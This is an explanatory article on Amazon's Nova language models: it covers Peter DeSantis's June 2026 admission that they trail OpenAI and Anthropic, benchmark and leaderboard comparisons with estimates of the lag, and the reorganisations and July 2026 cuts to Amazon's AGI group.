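# Amazon's admission that its AI models lag OpenAI and Anthropic, and its plan to catch up

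## What Peter DeSantis said in June 2026

Amazon sells access to other companies' AI models and also builds its own, the Nova family, which it launched in December 2024. On June 17, 2026, the business channel CNBC reported an interview with Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president who runs Amazon's models, custom chips and quantum computing research. DeSantis conceded that the models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads" and said he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year." That year runs to about June 2027, so the forecast is still open. Both quotations appear in The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Amazon is one of its largest investors.

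### Models, the frontier and the cloud

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers. A computer shows the model enormous quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it something.

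On the day of the CNBC report, DeSantis explained inference in a Paris talk that is available on Dailymotion. The system first converts the user's whole prompt into matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes a lot of computation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, fetching all the model's weights from memory for each token. Large models therefore keep costing money long after training ends.

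Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems that a computer can check. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. The frontier moves whenever a developer releases a better model, so a company can steadily improve its models without getting closer to it.

Developers also differ in how they let people use their models. With a closed model, such as Claude, customers send requests to computers run by the developer or a partner and don't receive the model's parameters. With an open-weight model, they can download the parameters, then run and modify the model themselves within the terms of a licence. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) writes that closed models generally cost more and are harder to customise but work out of the box, while open models have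 a reputation for being less secure.

Amazon's position in AI comes mostly from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, which rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as a roughly $150 billion-a-year business. One AWS service, Bedrock, is a marketplace where customers can choose among AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the French company Mistral and Amazon itself. Amazon therefore sold its own Nova models alongside the models that had outperformed them.

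### The admission

The Next Web's headline says Amazon admitted that it lags behind OpenAI and Anthropic, although DeSantis names neither company in the quoted words. The summary at the top of the article cuts the quotation off after "frontier", but the second half of the sentence limits his concession to the biggest and hardest workloads, the jobs that cloud customers run on computers. This leaves open the possibility that Amazon's models did well enough on ordinary jobs, like sorting customers' messages or answering questions about a product. Such models have commercial value because many businesses need a cheap model more than a brilliant one.

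The longer sentence is more favourable to Nova as an everyday product, but like the short one, it implies that Amazon was not among the leaders in June 2026. Many models can summarise an email. Models are called "frontier" for what they can do on the hardest jobs, so a developer whose models trail on that work doesn't have a frontier model. The Next Web similarly judged that Nova 2, the version current at the time, had not matched Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the most demanding business and research work, though its article gives no test scores for this.

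### The forecast

Paraphrases distorted DeSantis's forecast more, making it much stronger than his own words. The Next Web wrote that he hoped to "close the gap within a year". Pluang's *Amazon aims to rival OpenAI and Anthropic in advanced AI models* (2026), an investment app's digest of the CNBC report, describes a company goal of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic within the next year.

Amazon could be in the conversation about leading models without closing the gap, which would require matching or nearly matching the best of them. Informed people might well mention an Amazon model alongside the leaders if it ranked fifth, or if it were somewhat worse and far cheaper. DeSantis did not promise first place, and he described all of this as a hope. If nobody is talking about Amazon's models in June 2027, he will have been disappointed but will not have broken a commitment.

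He attached no benchmark to the hope either, as The Next Web pointed out. This fits how he has described the work before. In a profile that Amazon published soon after he took charge of the models, he said that what draws scientists to the company is "not just about publishing papers or winning benchmarks" and that they want to see customers use what they make. That may be a sensible way to run a product group, but it makes the forecast hard to judge. A fair test would be whether independent rankings in June 2027 place an Amazon model among the best few available that month. Matching the models of June 2026 wouldn't be enough, because Amazon's rivals will have had the same twelve months to improve theirs.

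DeSantis was more definite about quantum computers, which use the physics of very small things to solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't. In an interview on the same Wednesday, he predicted the "first commercially useful small-scale quantum computers" within "five-to-seven years", according to Arise TV's *Amazon says commercially useful quantum computers could arrive within seven years*. "Commercially useful" is also vague, but the prediction at least names a specific technology and a range of dates. The PYMNTS headline, *Amazon Exec Predicts Commercial Quantum Computers Could Launch in 2031*, again made his claim more precise by giving only the earliest year in the range.

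In his Paris talk, DeSantis said that building a frontier-scale model takes an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that the company has to decide what it wants a year or more before the model goes into production. On that schedule, any model that would fulfill his hope by June 2027 had to be at least in planning when he spoke. Amazon's later actions fit that schedule. Six weeks after the talk, it was winding down most of the Nova line to concentrate on a single new frontier model due in the autumn, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. On December 1, with six months left until June 2027, it released an open-weight model called Ergo.

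The Next Web lists three things that Amazon is relying on to catch up:

- **Chips.** Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, which could let it train and run models for less than it would pay using chips from Nvidia, the market leader.
- **Data.** Its shops and warehouses produce records that competitors cannot gather from the public internet, and Amazon can train models on them.
- **Cloud scale.** AWS already has the data centres, and the engineers who know how to run them, that a very large model requires.

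These are real assets, but only the data is exclusive to Amazon. Amazon also supplies Trainium chips and data centres to Anthropic on a very large scale, so one of the companies it is trying to catch shares any advantage they bring.

### DeSantis's career

DeSantis has spent his career on computing infrastructure. He joined Amazon in 1998. According to *Peter DeSantis*, a biography from Dartmouth, where he earned a degree in economics and computer science, he led the launch of Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) in 2006 as its general manager. EC2 rents out computers over the internet and became the core of AWS. In 2015 he led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, the chip designer that now produces Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. He ran the AWS data centres and customer support from 2016 to 2021, and then the division responsible for AWS's core computing services.

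In December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put DeSantis in charge of a new organisation that combined the model builders with the chip and quantum teams, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) reported. He had been responsible for the models for six months when he told CNBC that they had fallen short. Most of the shortfall predated his appointment, which may have made it easier to admit.

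DeSantis's career has not included machine learning research. In the Amazon profile he says that chips are the part of the business he knows best, and Jassy announced that Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robotics and reinforcement learning, would lead research on base models. DeSantis brings long experience of making computing cheap and dependable at large scale, and a belief in patience. His favourite precedent is AWS, which Amazon stuck with even though many people inside the company doubted it would amount to much.

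The precedent is a shaky argument about AI models. EC2, according to Platformer, started the cloud computing era. Amazon was persisting in a market it had largely opened itself, whereas in AI models it is chasing companies with several years' start. Patience helps in both cases, but a late entrant also needs the leaders to slow down or a way to move faster than they do.

### His wider views on AI

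Nick Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed DeSantis on stage in Paris at VivaTech, a large technology conference. DeSantis said that AI is only at its beginning. According to Amazon's published summary, the technology will not really transform anything until it has improved by "a couple more orders of magnitude". In the talk, he was referring to efficiency, though the summary sounds as if it means how clever the models are. He expected models to keep solving harder problems at an accelerating pace, but thought people spend too little time discussing how much money and power the models use.

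DeSantis estimated that the efficiency with which models carry out tasks had improved about tenfold in the last year or two, and said it needed to improve roughly another hundredfold "before this gets interesting". He wants to reduce the power needed for each unit of useful work. Thompson suggested tokens per watt as a measure, but DeSantis rejected it because a model can use more or less computation on each token. Some models write at length when they reason, while others write less and typically do more computation before each token, so counting tokens would make the wordier models look more efficient.

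He suspected that better chips, better models and people learning to use the models more economically would bring several more orders of magnitude of improvement over the next couple of years. This prediction is much bolder than the one about Amazon's own models, and it implies considerably faster progress than he had just described.

DeSantis was less radical about the design of future models than Amazon's summary suggests. Nearly all of today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. Thompson asked whether future models would be improved transformers or something fundamentally different, and DeSantis answered, "Both." He called the transformer "very durable" and said that Amazon, like the big labs, was working to make it cheaper, safer and easier to understand. He expects new architectures mainly for conversation between people and computers. People nod, interrupt and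 murmur agreement while someone else is still speaking, but current systems handle speech, vision and text more or less separately. He said a model would have to respond on "a 40 millisecond clock", or 25 times a second, to keep up.

Thompson also asked DeSantis whether he goes to five of his people or to a model when he needs an idea for improving a chip's memory. DeSantis thought humans would remain central to the most complex innovations for the foreseeable future. The hacking abilities of new models were a worry throughout the conference. "I think long term it favors defenders," DeSantis told Nolan (2026), in *At VivaTech, AI hype gives way to harder questions*, but he was concerned about the short term, while security teams are still learning what the new attacks look like.

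DeSantis oversees Amazon's chips and argued in the same talk for designing chips and models together, so the emphasis on cost suits him. He could still be right. If price is what keeps most businesses from using AI more widely, a company that is good at cheap computing has better prospects than a ranking of its models would suggest. But low prices would not help Amazon with the very demanding work on which DeSantis said it was behind, because those customers first need a model that can do the job.

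## How far behind the Nova models were

Amazon's first family of language models, Titan, dates from 2023 and never counted as a serious rival to the leading models. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* that Nova ended nearly two years of speculation about whether and when Amazon would launch models to compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### From Nova to Nova 2

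The first Nova language models, released in December 2024, were Micro, which handled only text, and Lite and Pro, which also accepted images and video. Amazon sold them largely on price. Nova Pro, the most capable of the three, cost developers $0.80 per million tokens they sent to the model and $3.20 per million tokens it generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, according to *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists Micro at $0.035 and $0.14.

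Nova Pro was roughly comparable to both rivals. It beat its main competitors at following complex instructions, summarising long texts, understanding videos, and reading and operating websites. But OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which helps a great deal with mathematics, science and programming. The first Nova models didn't do this.

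Nova Premier followed in April 2025. systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)* describes it as a model for complex reasoning and for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Premier was weak at complex reasoning. Amazon later reported that it scored 17.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored 94.6%.

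Amazon announced the second generation of Nova models on December 2, 2025. Nova 2 Lite was for everyday work such as customer-service chatbots and document processing, and Nova 2 Pro was for harder jobs like programming and long-range planning. Both could reason, and customers could choose how much reasoning they did. Nova 2 Omni took in text, images, video and speech and produced text and images. Nova 2 Sonic held spoken conversations.

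Most of the improvement came from reasoning, a technique OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, averages about ten benchmarks into a score called the Intelligence Index. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that Premier scored 32, while Nova 2 Pro scored 62 at its medium reasoning setting and 42 with reasoning switched off. Reasoning therefore accounted for 20 of the 30 points gained.

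Nova's price advantage also shrank as the models improved. Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and its output price was more than triple Nova Pro's. Token prices alone don't determine the cost of a job, because a model that reasons at length writes more tokens. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* compares the cost of running one set of benchmarks: about $662 for Nova 2 Pro, $817 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nova 2 Pro was 19% cheaper than Anthropic's model and 45% cheaper than Google's, whereas in 2024 Amazon had claimed to be 75% cheaper than the top competitors. Nova 2 Lite stayed closer to Amazon's original low pricing, at $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output.

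At launch, Amazon offered Nova 2 Pro only as a preview, and only to customers of a $100,000-a-year service for building custom models.

Amazon was closest to the leaders in speech. On a test of reasoning about spoken questions, Nova 2 Sonic scored 87%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime at 83%, though The Decoder notes that one of Google's models did better. Amazon also had people compare the two systems' answers. With the masculine voices, they preferred Sonic in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and GPT-Realtime in Hindi and Portuguese. Sonic was noticeably slower to start speaking, taking 1.39 seconds compared with 0.98 for GPT-Realtime.

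### The rivals Amazon chose

Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus above them. Amazon compared Nova 2 Lite with Haiku 4.5 and two other small models, and Nova 2 Pro with Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two of Google's Gemini models. In its announcement, Amazon counted the benchmarks on which Nova matched or beat each rival. Tallying the individual scores in its technical report gives the same count for four of the seven rivals and a slightly lower one for the other three.

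| Nova 2 model | Rival | Count Amazon announced | Count from the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Lite | GPT-5 Mini | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Pro | GPT-5.1 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

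The discrepancies are small, and Amazon may have updated some scores between the two documents. By either document's figures, Lite was a competitive small model. Pro, the model to compare with frontier models, had a big lead only over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was already replacing. Pro scored below Gemini 3 Pro Preview on more than half the tests. Amazon nonetheless wrote in the report's introduction that Nova 2 Pro "matches or exceeds" all of these rivals "across broad benchmarks".

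A count of wins also ignores their margins. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find the right button in a picture of a screen, Nova 2 Pro scored 88.1 to GPT-5.1's 28.5. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, it scored 61.5 to GPT-5.1's 76.3. Amazon's summary of the report's highlights lists 70.0 for SWE-bench, which Nova 2 Pro reached with extra computation and Amazon's own software steering it. Extra computation raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.2 to 82.0, so Nova trailed it by about 16 points without extra computation and 12 with it.

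Who ran the tests also matters. Amazon used published results for its rivals where it could find them and ran the remaining tests itself, following the rivals' documentation. It ran GPT-5.1 itself on six of the eight tests where Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat that model, compared with two of the eight where Nova 2 Pro lost.

This doesn't show that Amazon tested unfairly. Developers like to publish results that make their models look good, so the missing scores may have been for tasks GPT-5.1 did badly. Still, Amazon's engineers know how to get the best out of Nova and have less reason to learn to do the same with GPT-5.1.

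The two wins that rest on outside figures are more convincing. They came on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and τ²-Bench Telecom, in which a model works through simulated technical-support calls. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that Nova 2 Pro did just as well when Artificial Analysis tested it, scoring 79% on IFBench and 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom. On the telecom test it tied for first place with Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking, neither of which is in Amazon's tables. Nova 2 Pro was therefore among the best models at following instructions and handling support calls. It was behind on difficult science questions, fixing software and working at the command line, which fits DeSantis's later remark about the most demanding workloads.

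Amazon's main tables include no Opus model, so Sonnet 4.5 represents Anthropic's best. The most important omission is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) judge that for about six months after that release, OpenAI's coding model was not world class by most measures. Amazon may not have had time to test a model that was only days or weeks old, though it did include Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was also released that November.

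### The independent rankings

On the version of the Intelligence Index in use that December, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 73. Aigazine lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out later that month, at 73 as well, and Opus 4.5 at 70. Amazon had closed much of the gap in one generation, as Premier had trailed Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 41 points and Nova 2 Pro trailed it by 11.

The next version of the index used harder tests, which showed Nova 2 Pro further behind the leading models than the old ones had. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests that the best models had nearly mastered, including AIME 2025, and added harder ones, including a test of producing the kinds of documents and spreadsheets people make at work. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives the new scores as 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. LabIndex's *Amazon Nova 2*, a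 page on a small aggregator site, lists Nova 2 Pro at 36 and Premier at 19. All the models scored lower than before, but GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 lost 30% of their scores while Nova 2 Pro lost 42%.

By the time DeSantis spoke to CNBC, the leaders had new models and Amazon didn't. Artificial Analysis (2026) published another revision of the index on June 16, the day before the interview came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60, although customers could not use it then. Claude Opus 4.8 had 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55. The revision dropped the two tests that had suited Nova 2 Pro best. It removed IFBench, on which too many models now did well, and replaced the telecom test with a harder one about banking. Even if Nova had kept its 36, it would have been 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 8 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, Chinese models that anyone could download.

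That last comparison was perhaps the more awkward one for Amazon, because trailing Anthropic and OpenAI was normal in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts only two developers with a model above 50 at the start of that month. Google's best score in the June ranking was 46. By mid-July six developers were above 50, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, so a developer could evidently join the leading group quickly.

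Nova 2 Pro scored 62 and 36 on earlier versions of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview* gives an estimate of 14 on a later, harder version. Because the versions differ, each score can be compared only with other models' scores on the same version.

LMArena, later renamed Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then gives each model the strength, s, that best fits all the votes, assuming that model A beats model B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A model with twice the strength of another should therefore win two votes in three against it.

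Voters liked Amazon's models less than the Intelligence Index would suggest. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* around the turn of the year, two versions of Opus 4.5 ranked fourth and fifth, and GPT-5.1 ranked eighth. Amazon's highest-ranked model, an experimental Nova chat model labelled 12-10, was 64th. Nova 2 Lite was 124th and the original Nova Pro was 172nd. Small differences in rank mean little because many neighbouring models are nearly level, but the gap between 5th and 64th is too large to be noise.

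Six months later, Amazon was hardly taking part in Arena's leaderboard, although DeSantis hoped to be "in the conversation". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the arrival of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June, but no new Nova model between late April and late October.

### Counting the gap in months

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into time. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, describes a method that compares a model with the history of the best closed models. It works like this:

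1. Take the model's score, s, on some benchmark.
2. For every past date t, find the best score that any closed model had achieved by then. Call it F(t). It can only stay level or rise.
3. Find the first date on which F(t) was higher than s.
4. Subtract that date from the date of interest, which may be the model's release or today.

The answer is the model's lag. If no closed model had beaten the score, the lag is zero.

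Amazon's technical report has enough data to try to estimate how long Nova 2 Pro lagged its rivals, since their release dates are public. The results below are minimums because the tables cover only the rivals Amazon picked, and an older model that it left out may have passed the same score sooner.

| Benchmark | Nova 2 Pro | Earliest listed rival above it | Least lag at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
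| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.2 | None | 0 months |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support) | 92.7 | None | 0 months |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 (command-line tasks) | 41.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51 (September 2025) | 2 months |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92.3 | GPT-5, 94.6 (August 2025) | 4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 61.5 | GPT-5, 72.8 (August 2025) | 4 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 81.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.4 (June 2025) | 5 months |

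Nova 2 Pro was level with the frontier on some tests and at least five months behind on others. A larger gap in points didn't always mean a longer lag. The model scored 2.3 points below GPT-5 in mathematics and 11.3 points below it in fixing software, but both gaps correspond to four months. Scores near the top of a test have little room to differ, so a small gap there can represent a long lag.

The size of the lag depends as much on the date chosen as on the test, because the lag grows every month until Amazon releases a better model. Nova 2 was still Amazon's current generation on June 17, 2026, and by then it was at least a year behind on the science questions.

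Amazon's lag at launch was longer by Arena's ranking. The earliest closed model to rank above its experimental Nova of December 2025 was the version of OpenAI's o1 dated December 17, 2024, in 57th place, which puts Amazon just under twelve months behind. For the original Nova Pro, released in December 2024, the earliest was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, a lag of about thirteen months. Amazon had gained about a month on the leaders in a year, while its best entry ranked 108 places above Nova Pro.

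These estimates are uncertain. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 ranks only five places below Nova Pro, so a modest shift in the votes would turn the thirteen-month gap into more than twenty. The experimental model may also have differed from Nova 2 Pro, which isn't listed under that name. Lambert prefers broad indexes for this purpose, which makes sense because a developer may happen to do well on a single test. For the demanding work DeSantis was talking about, the Nova models seem to have been roughly five months to a year behind at launch, and about a year or more behind by the time he spoke.

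### Prasad's case against benchmarks

Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's models until DeSantis took over in December 2025, thought benchmarks were the wrong way to judge models. "I want real-world utility. None of these benchmarks are real," he told Heath (2025), in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*. Prasad argued that a fair test would need every developer to train on the same data and nobody to see the questions beforehand. Neither happens, so in his view the results are noisy and don't show what the models can do. Heath pointed out that this was a convenient view for Amazon, whose previous flagship ranked 79th on LMArena when they spoke.

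The criticism of benchmarks was convenient for Amazon, but much of it was right. Test questions leak onto the internet and from there into training data, and a model trained on the answers gets a high score by reproducing them. Researchers can also tune a model to a particular test, sometimes without meaning to. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives both as possible reasons why the leading models had reached 97% on AIME 2025, where the test no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but considers it the most useful summary of its kind.

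Nova lost ground to its rivals when the index was revised, which undercuts Prasad's argument because the new tests were better. They included 71 unpublished physics problems, which is close to the hidden test he was asking for, and exercises in producing documents and spreadsheets that were closer to ordinary paid work. If leaked questions had been inflating rivals' scores, Nova should have gained on them. Nova did even worse on Arena, which is hard to cheat by memorising answers because its users supply the questions. Noise could explain a few points or places in either direction, but it would not put Amazon behind on nearly every broad ranking.

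Amazon still used benchmarks to promote its models. On the day Heath published the interview, it announced Nova 2 with the counts of benchmark wins described above.

The Next Web credits Nova 2 with roughly 50,000 customers, but AWS says that more than 50,000 customers use "Amazon Nova models", which includes the whole family, even the cheap models from 2024. Amazon already claimed tens of thousands of companies in December 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how Nova 2 itself was received.

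The number of customers also doesn't show how much each one uses Nova. A company could process a hundred million tokens of text with Nova Micro for $3.50, and it would count the same as one that runs its business on Nova. The figure would also include any customers who send their easy work to Nova and their hard work to Claude, which Bedrock makes simple to do. Amazon wound down most of the Nova line that July despite the number of customers.

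Individual cases are more informative, although Amazon chose them. Siemens used Nova 2 to search its company documents, and the security firm Trellix used it to investigate threats. Amazon also built Nova Act, a service that operates websites, on a customised Nova 2 Lite. Amazon reported that Nova Act was 90% reliable on early customers' tasks, and that one customer, Sola Systems, was automating hundreds of thousands of processes a month, such as reconciling payments and updating medical records. These uses support Prasad's claim that a model far down the rankings can be worth paying for. Most are repetitive jobs, though, in which price and reliability matter more than exceptional ability.

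Amazon's own staff had plenty of models to choose from. Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, used Nova Act to test its websites and apps before launch. But when Andy Jassy introduced Nova in December 2024, he said that "a lot of our internal builders" were using Claude, and that they also used Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and "some of our own models", as Goldman reported. Nova 2 didn't exist yet, so his remarks don't show what engineers thought of the later models.

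Goldman also asked Prasad why Amazon didn't just have Anthropic build the models it needed. Prasad answered that Prime Video wanted to produce recaps of whole seasons and the advertising business wanted to generate videos, and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had nothing to offer for either.

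## How Amazon organised and reorganised its model builders

Amazon's model builders supplied businesses inside the company, including Prime Video, advertising and the Alexa voice assistant. They also built the models that AWS sold to outside customers, while trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### The AGI group under Prasad

Amazon set up its Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) group in 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could understand and learn much as a person does. The group's first goal was a language model good enough to revive Alexa. Amazon put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge. Goldman (2025) writes in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* that former Alexa executives held almost all the leading posts.

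More than a dozen employees who had worked on Alexa's AI told *Fortune* in 2024 that Amazon had wasted its head start in voice assistants. They said one reason was a shortage of suitable data, while Prasad urged the team to "get some magic" out of the model. These accounts predate Nova, so they describe only the group's early work.

The group soon had much more to build. The first Nova range, in December 2024, included language models, an image generator called Canvas and a video generator called Reel. A speech model, Sonic, followed in 2025. Jassy later credited Prasad with twelve foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) in two years. At the Nova 2 launch alone, Amazon (2025) announced four models and two services, Nova Act and Nova Forge. Nova Forge lets a company mix its own data into a partly trained Nova model to make a custom version.

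Offering a variety of models suited the way AWS does business. "There is never going to be one tool to rule the world," Jassy said when he introduced Nova. Fortune (2024) quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought this looked a lot like AWS's general strategy of offering customers many choices of processors and databases. Customer choice is a good argument for running a marketplace like Bedrock, but it doesn't follow that Amazon should build so many of the models itself.

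Each model ties up chips and researchers. If a company divides its computing power equally among five models, its best one gets a fifth of what a rival with the same number of chips can give a single model. Video and speech models also need their own data and specialists, and much of that work doesn't help a language model fix software. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* explains the later changes this way: Prasad's group had spread itself across text, images and video, and DeSantis then concentrated talent and scarce computing power on fewer projects.

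Breadth can't fully explain Amazon's lag, because OpenAI and Google also released image and video generators in those years and stayed at the frontier. But both already had leading language models, while Amazon was far behind and trying to build its whole range at once.

The result was a range of models that were useful but rarely the best available. Perloff describes them in *Amazon Tries to Move Beyond AI Basics* as a cheap and reliable alternative to rivals' models, but not a full replacement, even inside Amazon. Rufus, the company's shopping assistant, used both Nova and Anthropic's models.

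### The people from Adept and Covariant

Amazon brought in outside expertise through two deals in 2024. In June it hired David Luan, chief executive of the startup Adept, along with four other co-founders and some of the staff. Adept worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as booking a trip on a website. Luan had run research and engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models, experience that a group run by Alexa veterans probably needed. He and his colleagues joined Prasad's group, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024).

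Two months later Amazon hired Pieter Abbeel and the other founders of Covariant, a startup that made AI models for robots. Abbeel is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, using rewards as feedback.

In both deals, Amazon hired people and licensed technology without buying the company, though news reports often call the deals acquisitions. Adept carried on with its remaining employees. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly examined the Adept deal in 2024, because such arrangements can let a large company absorb a startup without a formal merger review. Such deals also depend heavily on the new employees staying. One Adept co-founder left Amazon after four months, and two more left after about a year.

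In December 2024, the month Nova launched, Amazon built a separate AGI Lab around the Adept team, with Luan in charge. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* describes the lab's work in San Francisco and Boston on useful agents and longer-term research. The Seattle news site GeekWire cites a report in The Information that the lab had about 80 people at its peak.

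The lab unveiled Nova Act in March 2025 and made it a full AWS service by December. Its customers included the car-rental company Hertz and the password manager 1Password. Luan wrote that Nova Act had topped REALBench, a ranking of agents, and that he found this satisfying "as the underdog".

The arrangement also separated research on agents from the work on Amazon's largest models. By its full release, Nova Act ran on the small Nova 2 Lite, which limited the difficulty of the tasks it could handle. Amazon later combined the two. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo, released a year later, as an "agentic reasoning model", meaning that Amazon built the agent's skills into the main model.

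### The merger under DeSantis

On December 17, 2025, two weeks after the launch of Nova 2, Jassy told employees that DeSantis would lead a new organisation combining the AGI group with chip design and quantum computing. In the message, which Amazon published, he wrote that the company often starts a new business wherever the need for it first arises and later reconsiders where it belongs. The AGI group had started this way, growing out of Alexa. Jassy also wanted the people who design models, chips and cloud software to work more closely together.

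Jassy announced in the same message that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. Goldman found this somewhat surprising because Prasad had just presented the new models at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference.

Abbeel took over the frontier model research team, which Jassy described as "the team that builds the base model". A base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. It can continue a passage but still follows instructions poorly. Developers teach it to follow them, and add skills such as programming and using software, in later stages called post-training. A weak base model limits what post-training can achieve, so Abbeel's team was the obvious place to start if Amazon wanted a much better model. He also continued his work with the robotics team.

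Luan announced his departure in February 2026. He wrote that Amazon had offered him chances to take on more, but that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Four of the five Adept co-founders had now left, less than two years after the deal. The fifth, Kelsey Szot, remained, as did Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept recruit, who led research on training agents, according to GeekWire.

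By then the Covariant deal looked like the more valuable of the two. Amazon had hired the person who would run its main AI project through that deal, although it had hired him to work on robots.

### The cuts of July 2026

On July 22, 2026, five weeks after the CNBC interview, Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in the AGI organisation. A spokesperson told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" and would continue to invest in large models. Amazon didn't disclose how many jobs it cut. It had cut 16,000 jobs across the company in January, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Trims AGI Team to Focus on Core Initiatives* describes the July round as one of several smaller ones since then.

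Amazon also confirmed that week that it was closing the AGI organisation's San Francisco site. The lab had 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept recruits had already left, so reports that describe the loss of an 80-person lab overstate its size. Amazon has not said how many people still worked there or what happened to the lab's staff in Boston. It said the frontier research under Abbeel would continue, and Nova Act stayed on sale.

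eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that the cuts included jobs in post-training, data services and model customisation. Some of these cuts are hard to reconcile with a push for the frontier, since a frontier model needs a great deal of post-training and data. Amazon may have lost little that Abbeel needed if the people it removed were maintaining the older Nova models, but it made its own task harder if they were experienced people who could have moved to his team. Public information doesn't show which of these happened.

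### What happened to the Nova models

On July 28, Business Insider cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Amazon had begun phasing out most of its main Nova models and was moving resources to Frontier Model Research (FMR), as Abbeel's team was now known. Some employees said that Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas were now in "KTLO" mode, short for "keep the lights on". Engineers use the phrase for software that they maintain for existing customers but no longer try to improve.

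KTLO is an internal decision about staff, and customers may never hear of it. Bedrock has a separate, public procedure for retiring models, which AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out:

1. An Active model is one that its developer is still working on. It stays on Bedrock for at least twelve months after launch.
2. When the developer decides to retire it, the model becomes Legacy for at least six months. New customers can't use it, and existing ones can't start new fine-tuning jobs, which adapt a model using their own data. They may also lose access if they stop using it for a while.
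3. On its end-of-life date, AWS switches the model off. Requests to it then fail unless the customer has a private arrangement, and customers have to move their own applications to another model.

Three of the four models were already in the second stage. AWS had made Premier a Legacy model on March 13, 2026, and Canvas and Reel on March 30. Omni was still in preview, and Amazon had set no date for ending it.

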